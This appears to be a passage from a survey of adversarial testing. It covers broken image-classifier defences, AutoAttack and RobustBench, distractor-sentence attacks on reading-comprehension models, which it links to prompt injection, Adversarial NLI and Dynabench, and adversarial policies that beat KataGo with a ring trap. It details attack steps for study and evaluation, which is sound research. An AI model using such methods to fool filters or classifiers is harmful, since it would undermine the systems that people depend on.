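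These methods broke six of the seven defences completely, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9%, and broke the seventh partly. The two defences without the flaw, both forms of adversarial training, kept accuracies of 47% and 15%. The attackers stayed within the limits each paper had set, so the original tests had been too weak.

The defences' inventors could have checked for warning signs. For example, an attacker who may change an image without limit should always succeed, because they could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. If the attack still fails on some images, something is wrong with the attack.

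Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen of the newer defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. This was more worrying because testing habits had improved. Hardly any papers on defences included an adaptive attack in 2017, and about a third did in 2018, but almost all of the papers proposing these thirteen defences did.

Many of the supposedly adaptive attacks were not adapted to the defence being tested. Researchers often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without considering what it would have to do differently against their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. They chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how many defences fail in general. But they reported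 every defence they chose, and all the inventors who replied accepted that the attacks worked. The same thing happened later with defences against prompt injection.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

One remedy for researchers testing their own defences with weak attacks is to give them all the same strong attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced one called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier attacks failed to make the model misclassify. Two follow the gradient in many steps and set the size of each step automatically. The third looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, ignores the gradient and tries random changes, keeping those that help. AutoAttack has no settings to adjust, so researchers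 can't weaken the test by choosing bad ones.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, their suite of adversarial attacks, on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that the drop exceeded 30 points for eight of the 49 defences that involved no randomness.

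*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. Its busiest ranking uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 of the 255 steps. The organisers run the attack themselves and exclude defences that have zero gradients, use randomness or solve an optimisation problem for each image, because no standard attack tests such defences reliably. These rules may exclude some good ideas, but the organisers preferred a credible ranking.

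AutoAttack falls between the static and adaptive attacks described earlier. It makes new altered images for each model, which is much better than reusing a stored set, but it always follows the same procedure, regardless of how a particular defence works.

AutoAttack can miss weaknesses in a defence, as it did with k-Winners-Take-All, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined. This defence keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values survive, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is useless to an attacker. The inventors reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, and AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%. The RobustBench team noticed that Square Attack, which needs no gradient, had lowered the accuracy by more than 10% after the gradient-based attacks had been run. They ran Square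 Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.4%.

AutoAttack now warns users when it detects that pattern, but someone has to find each new pattern first. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Croce and Hein do not really dispute this, since they offer AutoAttack only as a minimum test.

Scores under this standard attack have improved. Mądry and colleagues' 2018 model kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when Athalye and colleagues attacked it under almost the same limits. The leading model on RobustBench in 2021 kept 66.6%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best model now keeps 75.3%, compared with 93.6% without an attack. The most robust model therefore still fails on about a quarter of these very simple images when attacked. Progress may have slowed, since none of the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel took from RobustBench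 is newer than 2024.

Bunzel also compared RobustBench models with ordinary ones, which papers on defences rarely do. The averages below include old and weak models as well as the leading ones. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories. Attackers may change each pixel value by only half as much on ImageNet as on the two CIFAR datasets.

| Test | Best ordinary model, no attack | Average robust model, no attack | Average robust model, under attack |
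|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.1% | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet | 91.0% | 73.1% | 46.7% |

The first two columns differ partly because the best ordinary models use better designs. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the robust models were still less accurate, by 3.5 to 17.5 points on average, depending on the test. Ranking models by ordinary accuracy worked well for ImageNetV2, but a buyer who expects attacks would choose the wrong model that way.

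### Whether this is the right attacker

Nearly all of this research assumes an attacker who changes each pixel very slightly, but it is unclear who would attack this way. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, add a border or use a different picture. The result doesn't need to look identical to the original, because nobody else has seen the original.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued that anyone who studies a set of rules for attackers in the name of security should give at least one convincing example of a real system and a motivated attacker to which those rules apply. They did not want this research to stop, and they accepted that some researchers should prepare for future threats. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) similarly found it unclear how the standard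 threat model applies to image recognition systems in actual use.

In 2022 Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and industry stated the objection in the title of a paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify any real attacker who had used gradients to craft an attack. One of their cases involved a security company's deployed phishing detector, which judged images. The phishing pages that evaded it used crude tricks such as blurring or cropping a logo. This is evidence that people attack image recognition in use, though not in the way that most of the research assumes. All the figures in this section for accuracy under attack come from laboratory tests, and in most of those tests the attacker had a full copy of the model.

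An attacker can do much the same without gradients. Square Attack does so, although it needs to query the model up to 5,000 times per image. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could do something similar with malware by trying random changes and keeping the best one at each step. This shows that such attacks are possible, but not that anyone carries them out. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that the most practical attacks on intrusion detectors are simpler still, changing the data without any knowledge of the model or queries to it.

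Croce and colleagues defend the research on different grounds. They consider resistance to tiny changes necessary for security, though not sufficient, and warn that a good RobustBench score does not guarantee safety in use. They are right that it is necessary, because an attacker who may do anything to an image may also make tiny changes, so a model that fails against tiny changes cannot be robust against such an attacker. However, a defender who fixes this weakness first may be fixing the one that real attackers are least likely to use.

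The lack of known cases is also hard to interpret. A picture altered in this way looks normal, so if it got past a filter, the filter's owner might never find out. This is a reason to be cautious about claiming that such attacks never happen, but it isn't evidence that they do.

Even if the attacks are real, a robust model may not be the best response. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), Edward Raff and colleagues argue that whether to use one depends on how likely and frequent attacks are, and on how much accuracy a robust model loses. They judge attacks improbable in most businesses and recommend reducing the risk through other changes to a system's design.

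Bunzel's figures allow a rough comparison. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model is right 99.5% of the time, and we assume it always fails under attack. The most robust model is right 93.6% of the time without an attack and 75.3% of the time with one. If every mistake is equally harmful, the robust model is the better choice only when attackers have altered more than about 7% of the images, a share few systems will ever face. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about one image in 1,300. For a photo album, the ordinary model is clearly better. For a system that screens for something dangerous, the robust model could be the better choice despite its extra mistakes, unless the operator can stop the attacks more easily, for example by limiting how often strangers can query the model.

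## Reading comprehension tests and the attempt to make them adversarial

In image recognition, ordinary and adversarial benchmarks stayed separate. Language researchers tried to combine them by having people attack a model while the benchmark was being written. They began after a popular reading test proved much easier to pass than its scores suggested.

### SQuAD and the claims of 2018

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which contains 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Online workers, paid $9 an hour, wrote up to five questions about each paragraph. Every answer is a stretch of text in the paragraph, so a system only has to pick out the right words. The instructions encouraged workers to ask hard questions in their own words, but nobody wrote a question to defeat a particular system, and the paragraphs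 were not written to mislead.

SQuAD has two scores. Exact match is the share of questions on which the system's answer is identical to an accepted one. F1 gives partial credit. Let P be the share of the words in the system's answer that also appear in the accepted answer, and R the share of the accepted answer's words that the system found. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the accepted answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system answers "monsoon trough". SQuAD's scoring ignores "the", which leaves four words in the accepted answer. Both of the system's words are among them, so precision is 1, but the other two are missing, so recall is 0.5. F1 is therefore 0.67, and exact match is zero. The published F1 is the average over all questions.

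Rajpurkar and colleagues scored people by grading one worker's answers against those of the others. People scored 86.8% on F1 and 77.0% on exact match. They lost most of their marks over needless or missing words, as in the monsoon example, rather than over real disagreements. The best program in the paper scored 51.0% on F1.

Neural networks closed the gap within two years. In January 2018 Alibaba announced an exact match score of 82.44, compared with 82.304 for people on the leaderboard at the time, according to Alizila's *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*. Microsoft (2018) reported 82.650 for a model it had submitted a few days earlier. The press overstated these results. Fortune ran a Bloomberg story under the title *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), and CNN reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading.

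Alibaba's lead is about 14 questions in 10,000, on a measure that marks a person's answer wrong if it contains one extra word. The fact-checking charity Full Fact (2018) rejected CNN's claim and quoted the test's creator: "Even elementary school reading comprehensions are harder".

### Distracting sentences

Six months before these announcements, Jia and Liang (2017) had shown in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* how easily such systems could fail. They added one sentence to the end of each paragraph. The sentence resembled the question but did not answer it, so the correct answer stayed the same.

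One of their paragraphs is about American football. It mentions that John Elway played in Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the question asks for the name of the quarterback who was 38 in that game. The attack has four steps:

1. A program changes the details of the question. Here 38 becomes 37, and Super Bowl XXXIII becomes Champ Bowl XXXIV.
2. It picks a false answer of the same type as the true one, in this case the name Jeff Dean.
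3. It combines the two into a statement, using about 50 hand-written rules.
4. Online workers correct the grammar, producing up to five versions, and other workers reject any that are ungrammatical or contradict the true answer.

The resulting sentence was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." A leading system that had correctly answered "John Elway" now answered "Jeff Dean".

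Jia and Liang tested this on sixteen published models with 1,000 questions. In the weaker form, every model got the same randomly chosen version of the sentence. In the stronger form, the program tried all the approved versions on each model and kept the one that produced the worst answer.

| Test | Average F1 of sixteen models | F1 of people |
|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 75.4% | 92.6% |
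| One random added sentence | 46.6% | 89.2% |
| The most damaging of up to five sentences | 36.4% | 79.5% |

People's scores drop in the last row mostly because the test counts only the worst of several answers to the same question, and anyone who answers repeatedly will occasionally slip. The models' wrong answers came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people's wrong answers.

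A third attack searched for the sequence of ten English words that most reduced a particular model's score, whether or not the sequence was grammatical. It lowered the average F1 of four models to 6.7%. The sequences were much less effective on models they weren't made for. One system scored 2.7% against sequences made for it, but between 46% and 61% against those made for the other three.

Jia and Liang retrained one model on paragraphs with distracting sentences, and its F1 under attack rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different false answers, its F1 fell to 39.2%. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject names like Jeff Dean, which the original attack used as false answers. Many of the image defences in the previous section also stopped only the attack that their inventors had tried.

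Jia and Liang used an attacker to test the understanding of research models in a laboratory, and it is hard to see who would profit from adding false statements about quarterbacks to an encyclopedia. But their method is a forerunner of prompt injection, because the attacker controls part of what the system reads. The sentences they added contained no instructions, but irrelevant statements were enough to make the models answer wrongly.

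### Shortcuts that work on the test

Jia and Liang found that models resisted the attack better when the question and the original paragraph shared a run of words, which suggested that the models were largely matching words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested a similar suspicion on a related task, natural language inference (NLI). In NLI, a system decides whether one piece of text implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

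McCoy and colleagues suspected three shortcuts. A model might answer "implies" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first, whenever they appear there as an unbroken run, or whenever they form a complete grammatical unit of the first. Each rule often works, but each also has clear exceptions:

- "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor".
- "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced".
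- "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept".

They generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates and called the set HANS. The shortcuts give the right answer on half the pairs and the wrong answer on the other half. Then they tested four models trained on MultiNLI, a standard NLI dataset. The best, Google's language model BERT, scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test. All four were nearly always right on HANS pairs where the shortcuts worked. Where the shortcuts failed, the models were right less than 10% of the time in most cases, although guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swapped the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Linguists who took a sample of the test scored 97%, and online workers scored 76%.

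Much of this comes from the training data. MultiNLI contained 2,158 examples that supported the first shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it. The ordinary test set came from the same source, so a model that relied on the shortcut lost few marks on it. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS.

McCoy and colleagues chose the sentences in HANS from a theory about grammar, without using any model's output, and gave every model the same ones, so HANS was not an attack. Jia and Liang's program, by contrast, kept whatever most lowered the score of the model being tested. The low scores on HANS show a weakness that an attacker could exploit, but they don't measure how often an attacker would succeed. Retraining worked on HANS partly because nobody looked for a different weakness afterwards.

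### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built the benchmark in *Adversarial NLI* by paying people to fool a model, retraining the model on their examples, and then paying people to fool the retrained model.

In each round, a worker saw a short passage and a target label, such as "implies". The worker wrote a sentence that had that relation to the passage but that the model might mislabel. The worker immediately saw the model's answer and its confidence in each label. If the answer was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones. If the answer was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement. Workers earned a bonus for each confirmed error.

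One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote the statement that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The passage implies this statement, but the model labeled it as neither implied nor contradicted.

The test set for each round contained only confirmed model errors. The training set also included sentences that had failed to fool the model. In rounds 2 and 3, the target was a group of models built on RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT. The software picked one at random for each attempt so that workers would not just exploit the quirks of a single model.

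| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, retrained |
| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction and others |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Average tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Confirmed model errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Target model's accuracy on the test set | 0% | 19.3% | 20.4% |
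| RoBERTa's accuracy after training on all rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

The rate of confirmed errors measures how often people fooled the model while they could see its answers. It fell by more than half after the first round. In round 3 it rose slightly because the passages were more varied, but on Wikipedia passages alone it fell again, to 6.9%. The models were becoming harder to fool, though amateurs could still fool them after a few tries.

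BERT's test accuracy in round 1 was zero because the test contained only examples it had already gotten wrong, not because BERT was always wrong. The last row is more informative, since the workers had not seen that model. It got 92.6% on SNLI, an older NLI benchmark with no adversary, but less than 50% on rounds 2 and 3, where guessing would get 33%.

### Dynabench

Facebook then turned the procedure into a public website. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, describe a platform where anyone could try to fool a current model in a web browser, with other people checking the results. They argued that the average case is much less interesting than the worst case for systems that must deal with people in critical settings. The site started with four tasks:

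| Task | Rounds | Examples | Confirmed model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Sentiment analysis | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Hate speech detection | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing error rates between tasks, because the tasks used different models and web pages. The NLI error rate is also much higher than the rates in Adversarial NLI, even though nearly all of the NLI examples came from that paper. The two papers probably counted unsuccessful attempts differently.

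Of the four tasks, hate speech detection has the most obvious real adversaries, since people who want to post abuse have a reason to reword it until it gets past a filter. The Dynabench team hired and trained analysts to act as these adversaries. The team started with a RoBERTa model trained on 470,000 hateful and abusive statements and retrained it after each round. Error rates fell over the four rounds, and the final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests. These results are good evidence that repeated attacks and retraining can improve a filter, but weaker evidence about how it would perform against real abusers, because the analysts invented their messages and HateCheck is a fixed test.

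The method cost more than ordinary data collection. Kiela and colleagues put Adversarial NLI at about $1.00 per example, including checking, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI. They expected costs to rise as models became harder to fool, but hoped the tests would stay useful longer.

Dynabench was originally meant for fooling live models, but it soon became a more general service in which that was one use among several. Facebook released it in 2020 (Facebook AI, *Dynaboard*, 2021). A new feature, Dynaboard, ran submitted models in the cloud and measured their speed, memory use and robustness as well as their accuracy (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, *Dynaboard*, 2021). *Dynatask* (2022) added software for creating new tasks. Facebook then handed the project over to MLCommons, the organisation behind the MLPerf hardware benchmarks, and the page for Facebook Research's *dynabench*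 code now directs visitors there. MLCommons formed a working group to develop the platform and said it broadly aimed to host benchmarks for data, algorithms and models.

### Fooling one model and ranking many

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agreed that the existing language benchmarks were broken but thought that choosing examples that fool a current model was the wrong way to fix them. They wanted tests that cover the whole task, have reliable labels, are large enough to detect small improvements, and don't reward social bias. They argued that choosing examples this way doesn't guarantee any of these qualities.

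Their main objection concerns fairness between models. Suppose two equally good models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, with no errors in common. If a test consists only of the questions the first model got wrong, the first model scores 0% and the second 100%. Developers could therefore climb the leaderboard with a model that makes different mistakes but not fewer. Selecting questions this way can also remove everything the target model already does well, so the test would not reveal that a later model had lost one of those skills.

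The results of Adversarial NLI support this to some extent. After both models were trained on the same data, XLNet scored lower than RoBERTa on MultiNLI, 89.6% to 91.0%. It also scored lower in round 1, where the workers had tried to fool BERT, but higher in rounds 2 and 3, where they had tried to fool RoBERTa. ImageNetV2's new photographs had hardly changed the ranking of models, but here the ranking depended on which model the workers had attacked.

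Kiela and colleagues anticipated much of this. They recommended using several different kinds of model as targets, so that no single model's quirks would dominate, and testing new models on every earlier round as well as on good ordinary benchmarks. Some people worried that annotators trying to fool a model would write unnatural text, and Kiela and colleagues replied that developers could mix this text with ordinary data. An earlier study of question answering had found that training on adversarial data alone made a model worse on ordinary questions, but training on both kinds of data did not. They admitted that no one can choose examples to suit models that don't exist yet, and called this "a very valid criticism".

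Bowman and Dahl are right about rankings, but their goal was to measure understanding. An operator defending a particular filter cares about the errors peculiar to it, because attackers will look for those. A stored collection of another model's errors is a poor substitute for that search. Bowman and Dahl supported a version of the search themselves, suggesting that frequent ordinary tests be supplemented with occasional competitions to compare how hard it is to find valid examples that fool each of several systems. Each model would then be attacked separately, which a shared test set cannot do.

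### Whether the loop keeps working

Even if the data were fair, repeated rounds might stop producing better models. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) studied this mathematically in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, under assumptions that favor the method. They assumed that people can find all the errors of the current model and sample from them fairly, that all the labels are correct, and that a perfect model is possible in principle. Each new round's data mixes the original data with the errors of every earlier model. They also assumed that developers can always train a model that is wrong on at most a small share, ε, of the current mixture. The final system takes a majority vote of the models from all the rounds.

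The first few rounds then greatly reduce errors. Suppose that ε is 1% and that the original data match the cases of interest. The first model is wrong on at most 1% of cases. Those errors make up half of the mixture in the second round. The second model is wrong on at most 1% of the whole mixture, and therefore on at most 2% of that half. So the two models are both wrong on at most 2% of 1% of cases, or 0.02%. A majority vote of three models is wrong only where at least two of them are wrong, and the same reasoning limits this to 0.11% of cases. In general, three rounds reduce the error from about ε to a multiple of ε².

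After that, progress can stall. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds from three upwards, there are situations in which the final error is at least ε²/8. More rounds may lower the multiple of ε², but they cannot guarantee a better rate. This is because each round's share of the mixture shrinks as errors from more rounds are added, so a new model can get more of the old cases wrong while staying within its 1% limit.

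This undermines one argument Kiela and colleagues made in defense of Dynabench, that people would eventually find and fix every weakness as long as earlier rounds still counted. In the theory, weaknesses can remain even though earlier rounds still count and the people are perfect.

The proof shows only that progress can stall. To see how often it might, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process on CIFAR-10 and SNLI. In place of human writers, they used a program that gave more weight to misclassified examples. The average error across 100 runs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI levelled off above zero, although zero was attainable. They also describe a more elaborate design that reduces the error to a multiple of ε³, but it needs nine rounds of data collection arranged in a particular order. They knew of no published study that had gone beyond 20 rounds of any kind.

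Wrong labels make the problem worse, because every model will get many randomly labeled examples wrong, and people searching for errors will keep finding these examples. Shirali and colleagues prove that if the share of such examples is larger than ε, they can eventually make up a substantial part of the data. This is a good reason for the checking that makes the method expensive. In Adversarial NLI, a linguist who reviewed 500 examples from each round found only 3% to 4% ambiguous or debatable.

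The theory concerns average error on a fixed population of cases, with robustness left to later work. It gives reason to doubt that endless rounds will keep producing better models, but it doesn't affect the value of a single round as a test of how easily people can fool a given model.

The scores in this section come from models that date from 2020 or earlier, and language models have improved greatly since. Kiela and colleagues noted that even GPT-3, released in 2020, did barely better than guessing on Adversarial NLI when it saw only a few examples first. A high score from a current model would be hard to interpret, because the workers wrote the sentences to fool BERT and RoBERTa. Nie and colleagues also published the sentences with their answers, so a newer model may have seen them in training. To learn how easily people can fool a current model, researchers have to let people test that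 model directly.

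## Go programs that beat champions and lose to weak opponents

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A Go program's opponent wants it to lose and chooses each move after seeing the program's last one, so an ordinary game against a strong player already looks like an adversarial test.

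### How Go programs get their ratings

In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Lee later called such programs an "entity that cannot be defeated" (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*). KataGo, a free program that David Wu published in 2019, is even stronger.

Go ratings usually follow the Elo system, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win:

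P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 400 points, for example, predicts about ten wins in eleven games.

Top professionals rarely play KataGo in serious matches, so Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated its rating through a chain of comparisons. An older program, ELF OpenGo, had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. An early version of KataGo was slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo, and later versions were stronger still. KataGo also plays better when it examines more possible continuations, counted in "visits", before each move. Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's rating at 512 visits to be about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the best human player. With that gap, the human would be expected to win about one game in 44.

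The chain depends on strength being transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. That seemed a safe assumption for strong players. KataGo had also learned Go by playing tens of millions of games against itself, so one would expect it to have met any easy trick and learned to counter it. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

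### Training a program to beat KataGo

The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see the network's parameters, and KataGo did not change during the attack. Wang and colleagues also had to rule out that they had simply built a better Go player, so they looked for an attacker that beat KataGo but lost to people whom KataGo could beat.

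In ordinary self-play, a program learns from both sides of its games. Wang and colleagues instead had their attacker play against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker started from random play and would have lost every game against the full program, so it first trained against early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version or one with more search.

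The first attacker exploited the way KataGo ended games. Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo, playing without search, would pass while it was behind under the scoring rules in use. The attacker won 99.9% of these games after training with 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost every game.

The researchers trained a second attacker against the patched program, using what they estimated was about 14% of KataGo's training compute (a later estimate was 10%). It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, far more than KataGo needs to outplay the best human players. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

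The attacker itself was a poor player. A Go novice on the team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. Wang and colleagues also let the public play it on KGS, an online Go server, where it earned a novice's rank of about 17 kyu over more than 2,300 games.

### The cyclic-group weakness

The attack has four stages:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones that looks as good as dead.
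2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. The attacker fills the ring's last liberties and captures all of it, which is usually enough to win the game.

KataGo has many chances to escape, for instance by capturing the small group inside the ring. In one game the team analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. The attacker began its encirclement at move 74, and KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189. The team's Go expert thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found the saving move. In such games, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until just before the capture.

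Wu suspects that the network counts a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring of stones, that information returns to where it started, so the network may count the same liberties repeatedly and rate the group as very safe. This is a hypothesis, but Wang and colleagues found evidence that the ring itself matters. They made pairs of positions that differed by only a stone or two, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other. The change barely affected the actual state of the game, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

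More search helps, though not reliably. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had made the losing move at 1,600. But in five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

### People repeat the attack

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then tried the strategy without a computer's help. The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* puts his strength at about sixth-dan amateur, which is below professional level and roughly that of an international master in chess. He won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that someone outside the team was running on KGS, the strongest program available there at the time. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo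 and another program, Leela Zero, when each was running at 100,000 visits.

Other players have since used the strategy to beat several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt, which is not open to inspection. These games show that the weakness exists in programs that the public uses as well as in a laboratory copy of KataGo.

### Playing to win and searching for errors

A professional who plays KataGo tries to make good moves, because good moves work against anyone. Giving away most of the board to build a trap that a beginner could escape is a terrible plan against nearly every opponent. A player would choose it only if they knew about KataGo's particular error, and serious games take too long to find that error by trying thousands of strange plans. The attacker played about a million games against KataGo, and its training favoured whatever won, even if it would have worked badly against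 anyone else.

Self-play has a similar limitation. When KataGo plays a copy of itself, both sides misjudge rings in the same way, so neither is likely to set the trap. Rings are also rare in normal games, so the network gets little training on them.

Elo ratings can't show this kind of weakness because they give each player a single number, and no single number can fit all of the attacker's results. Its 97.3% win rate against KataGo implies a rating about 620 points above KataGo's, and therefore more than 1,200 points above the best human player's, but its games against the public imply a novice's rating.

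KataGo's high rating still correctly predicts how it does against ordinary opponents, which is what most of its users need. But the rating measures average performance against opponents who were trying to play well. An adversarial test needs an opponent who searches for this particular program's errors and can keep trying until an attack works. Some human players come close, since they can play the same program many times and adjust. Even so, Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring weakness before their attack, although enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019.

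### Three defences

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original attacker could no longer beat KataGo when KataGo used a moderate amount of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new version, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. The first two rows of the table give results from Wang and colleagues, and the remaining rows give the main results from the 2024 paper. The last column compares the compute used to train the attacker with the compute used to train the program it attacked. The attacker's total includes the training of any earlier attacker it started from.

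| Program attacked | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on rings | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on rings | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
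| KataGo, May 2024, trained on rings | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| New program with a different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

A share well below 100% means that the attack took much less compute than training KataGo. Any program wins half its games against a copy of itself, so someone who used as much compute as KataGo's developers could win 50% of games without finding any weakness.

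The KataGo rows show the difference between a static attack and an adaptive one. Tseng and colleagues trained two attackers against the December 2023 version, one that used rings and one that used a new method. The second got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing in time. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits, though far fewer when KataGo searched more. In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May the ring attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the other's from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older attacker against the May version, using less than 1% of the compute that had gone into KataGo, and it won 75% of games.

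The second defence repeated this exchange on purpose. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. This is much like the procedure behind Adversarial NLI, with a program in place of the paid workers. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against, but a further round of attack produced a new attacker that beat it more than half the time at 4,096 visits. All the attackers in this series used rings. A person who can beat one version of the trick can almost certainly beat the rest, but KataGo had to learn them one at a time. The nine attack rounds used 18 times as much compute as the nine defence rounds.

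The defence had some effect. An attacker that had not taken part in the nine rounds won 81% of games against the final KataGo at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The defence lowered KataGo's ordinary strength by only about 107 rating points, and it remained far better than any human player.

The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Such a network might struggle with rings larger than the area it processes at once, according to *Beyond the Board* by FAR.AI, the research organisation behind much of this work. So Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which processes the whole board at once. It played at about the level of a top professional and won two of three games against professionals, but it had the same weakness. In one position that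 Black was winning, it gave White an 80% chance of winning. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate fell to 2%. The 467% in the table is high mainly because the new program itself had so little training.

Because the convolutional network has been ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely explanation. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead. Wu and colleagues (2024) found that a network combining both designs handled ring positions better but still misjudged some of them.

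These results do not show how well today's KataGo would do. The KataGo project released the first of a series of larger and stronger networks in May 2024. Tseng and colleagues did not attack these networks, because they would have had to adapt their own software first.

### Whether the attacker had too much access

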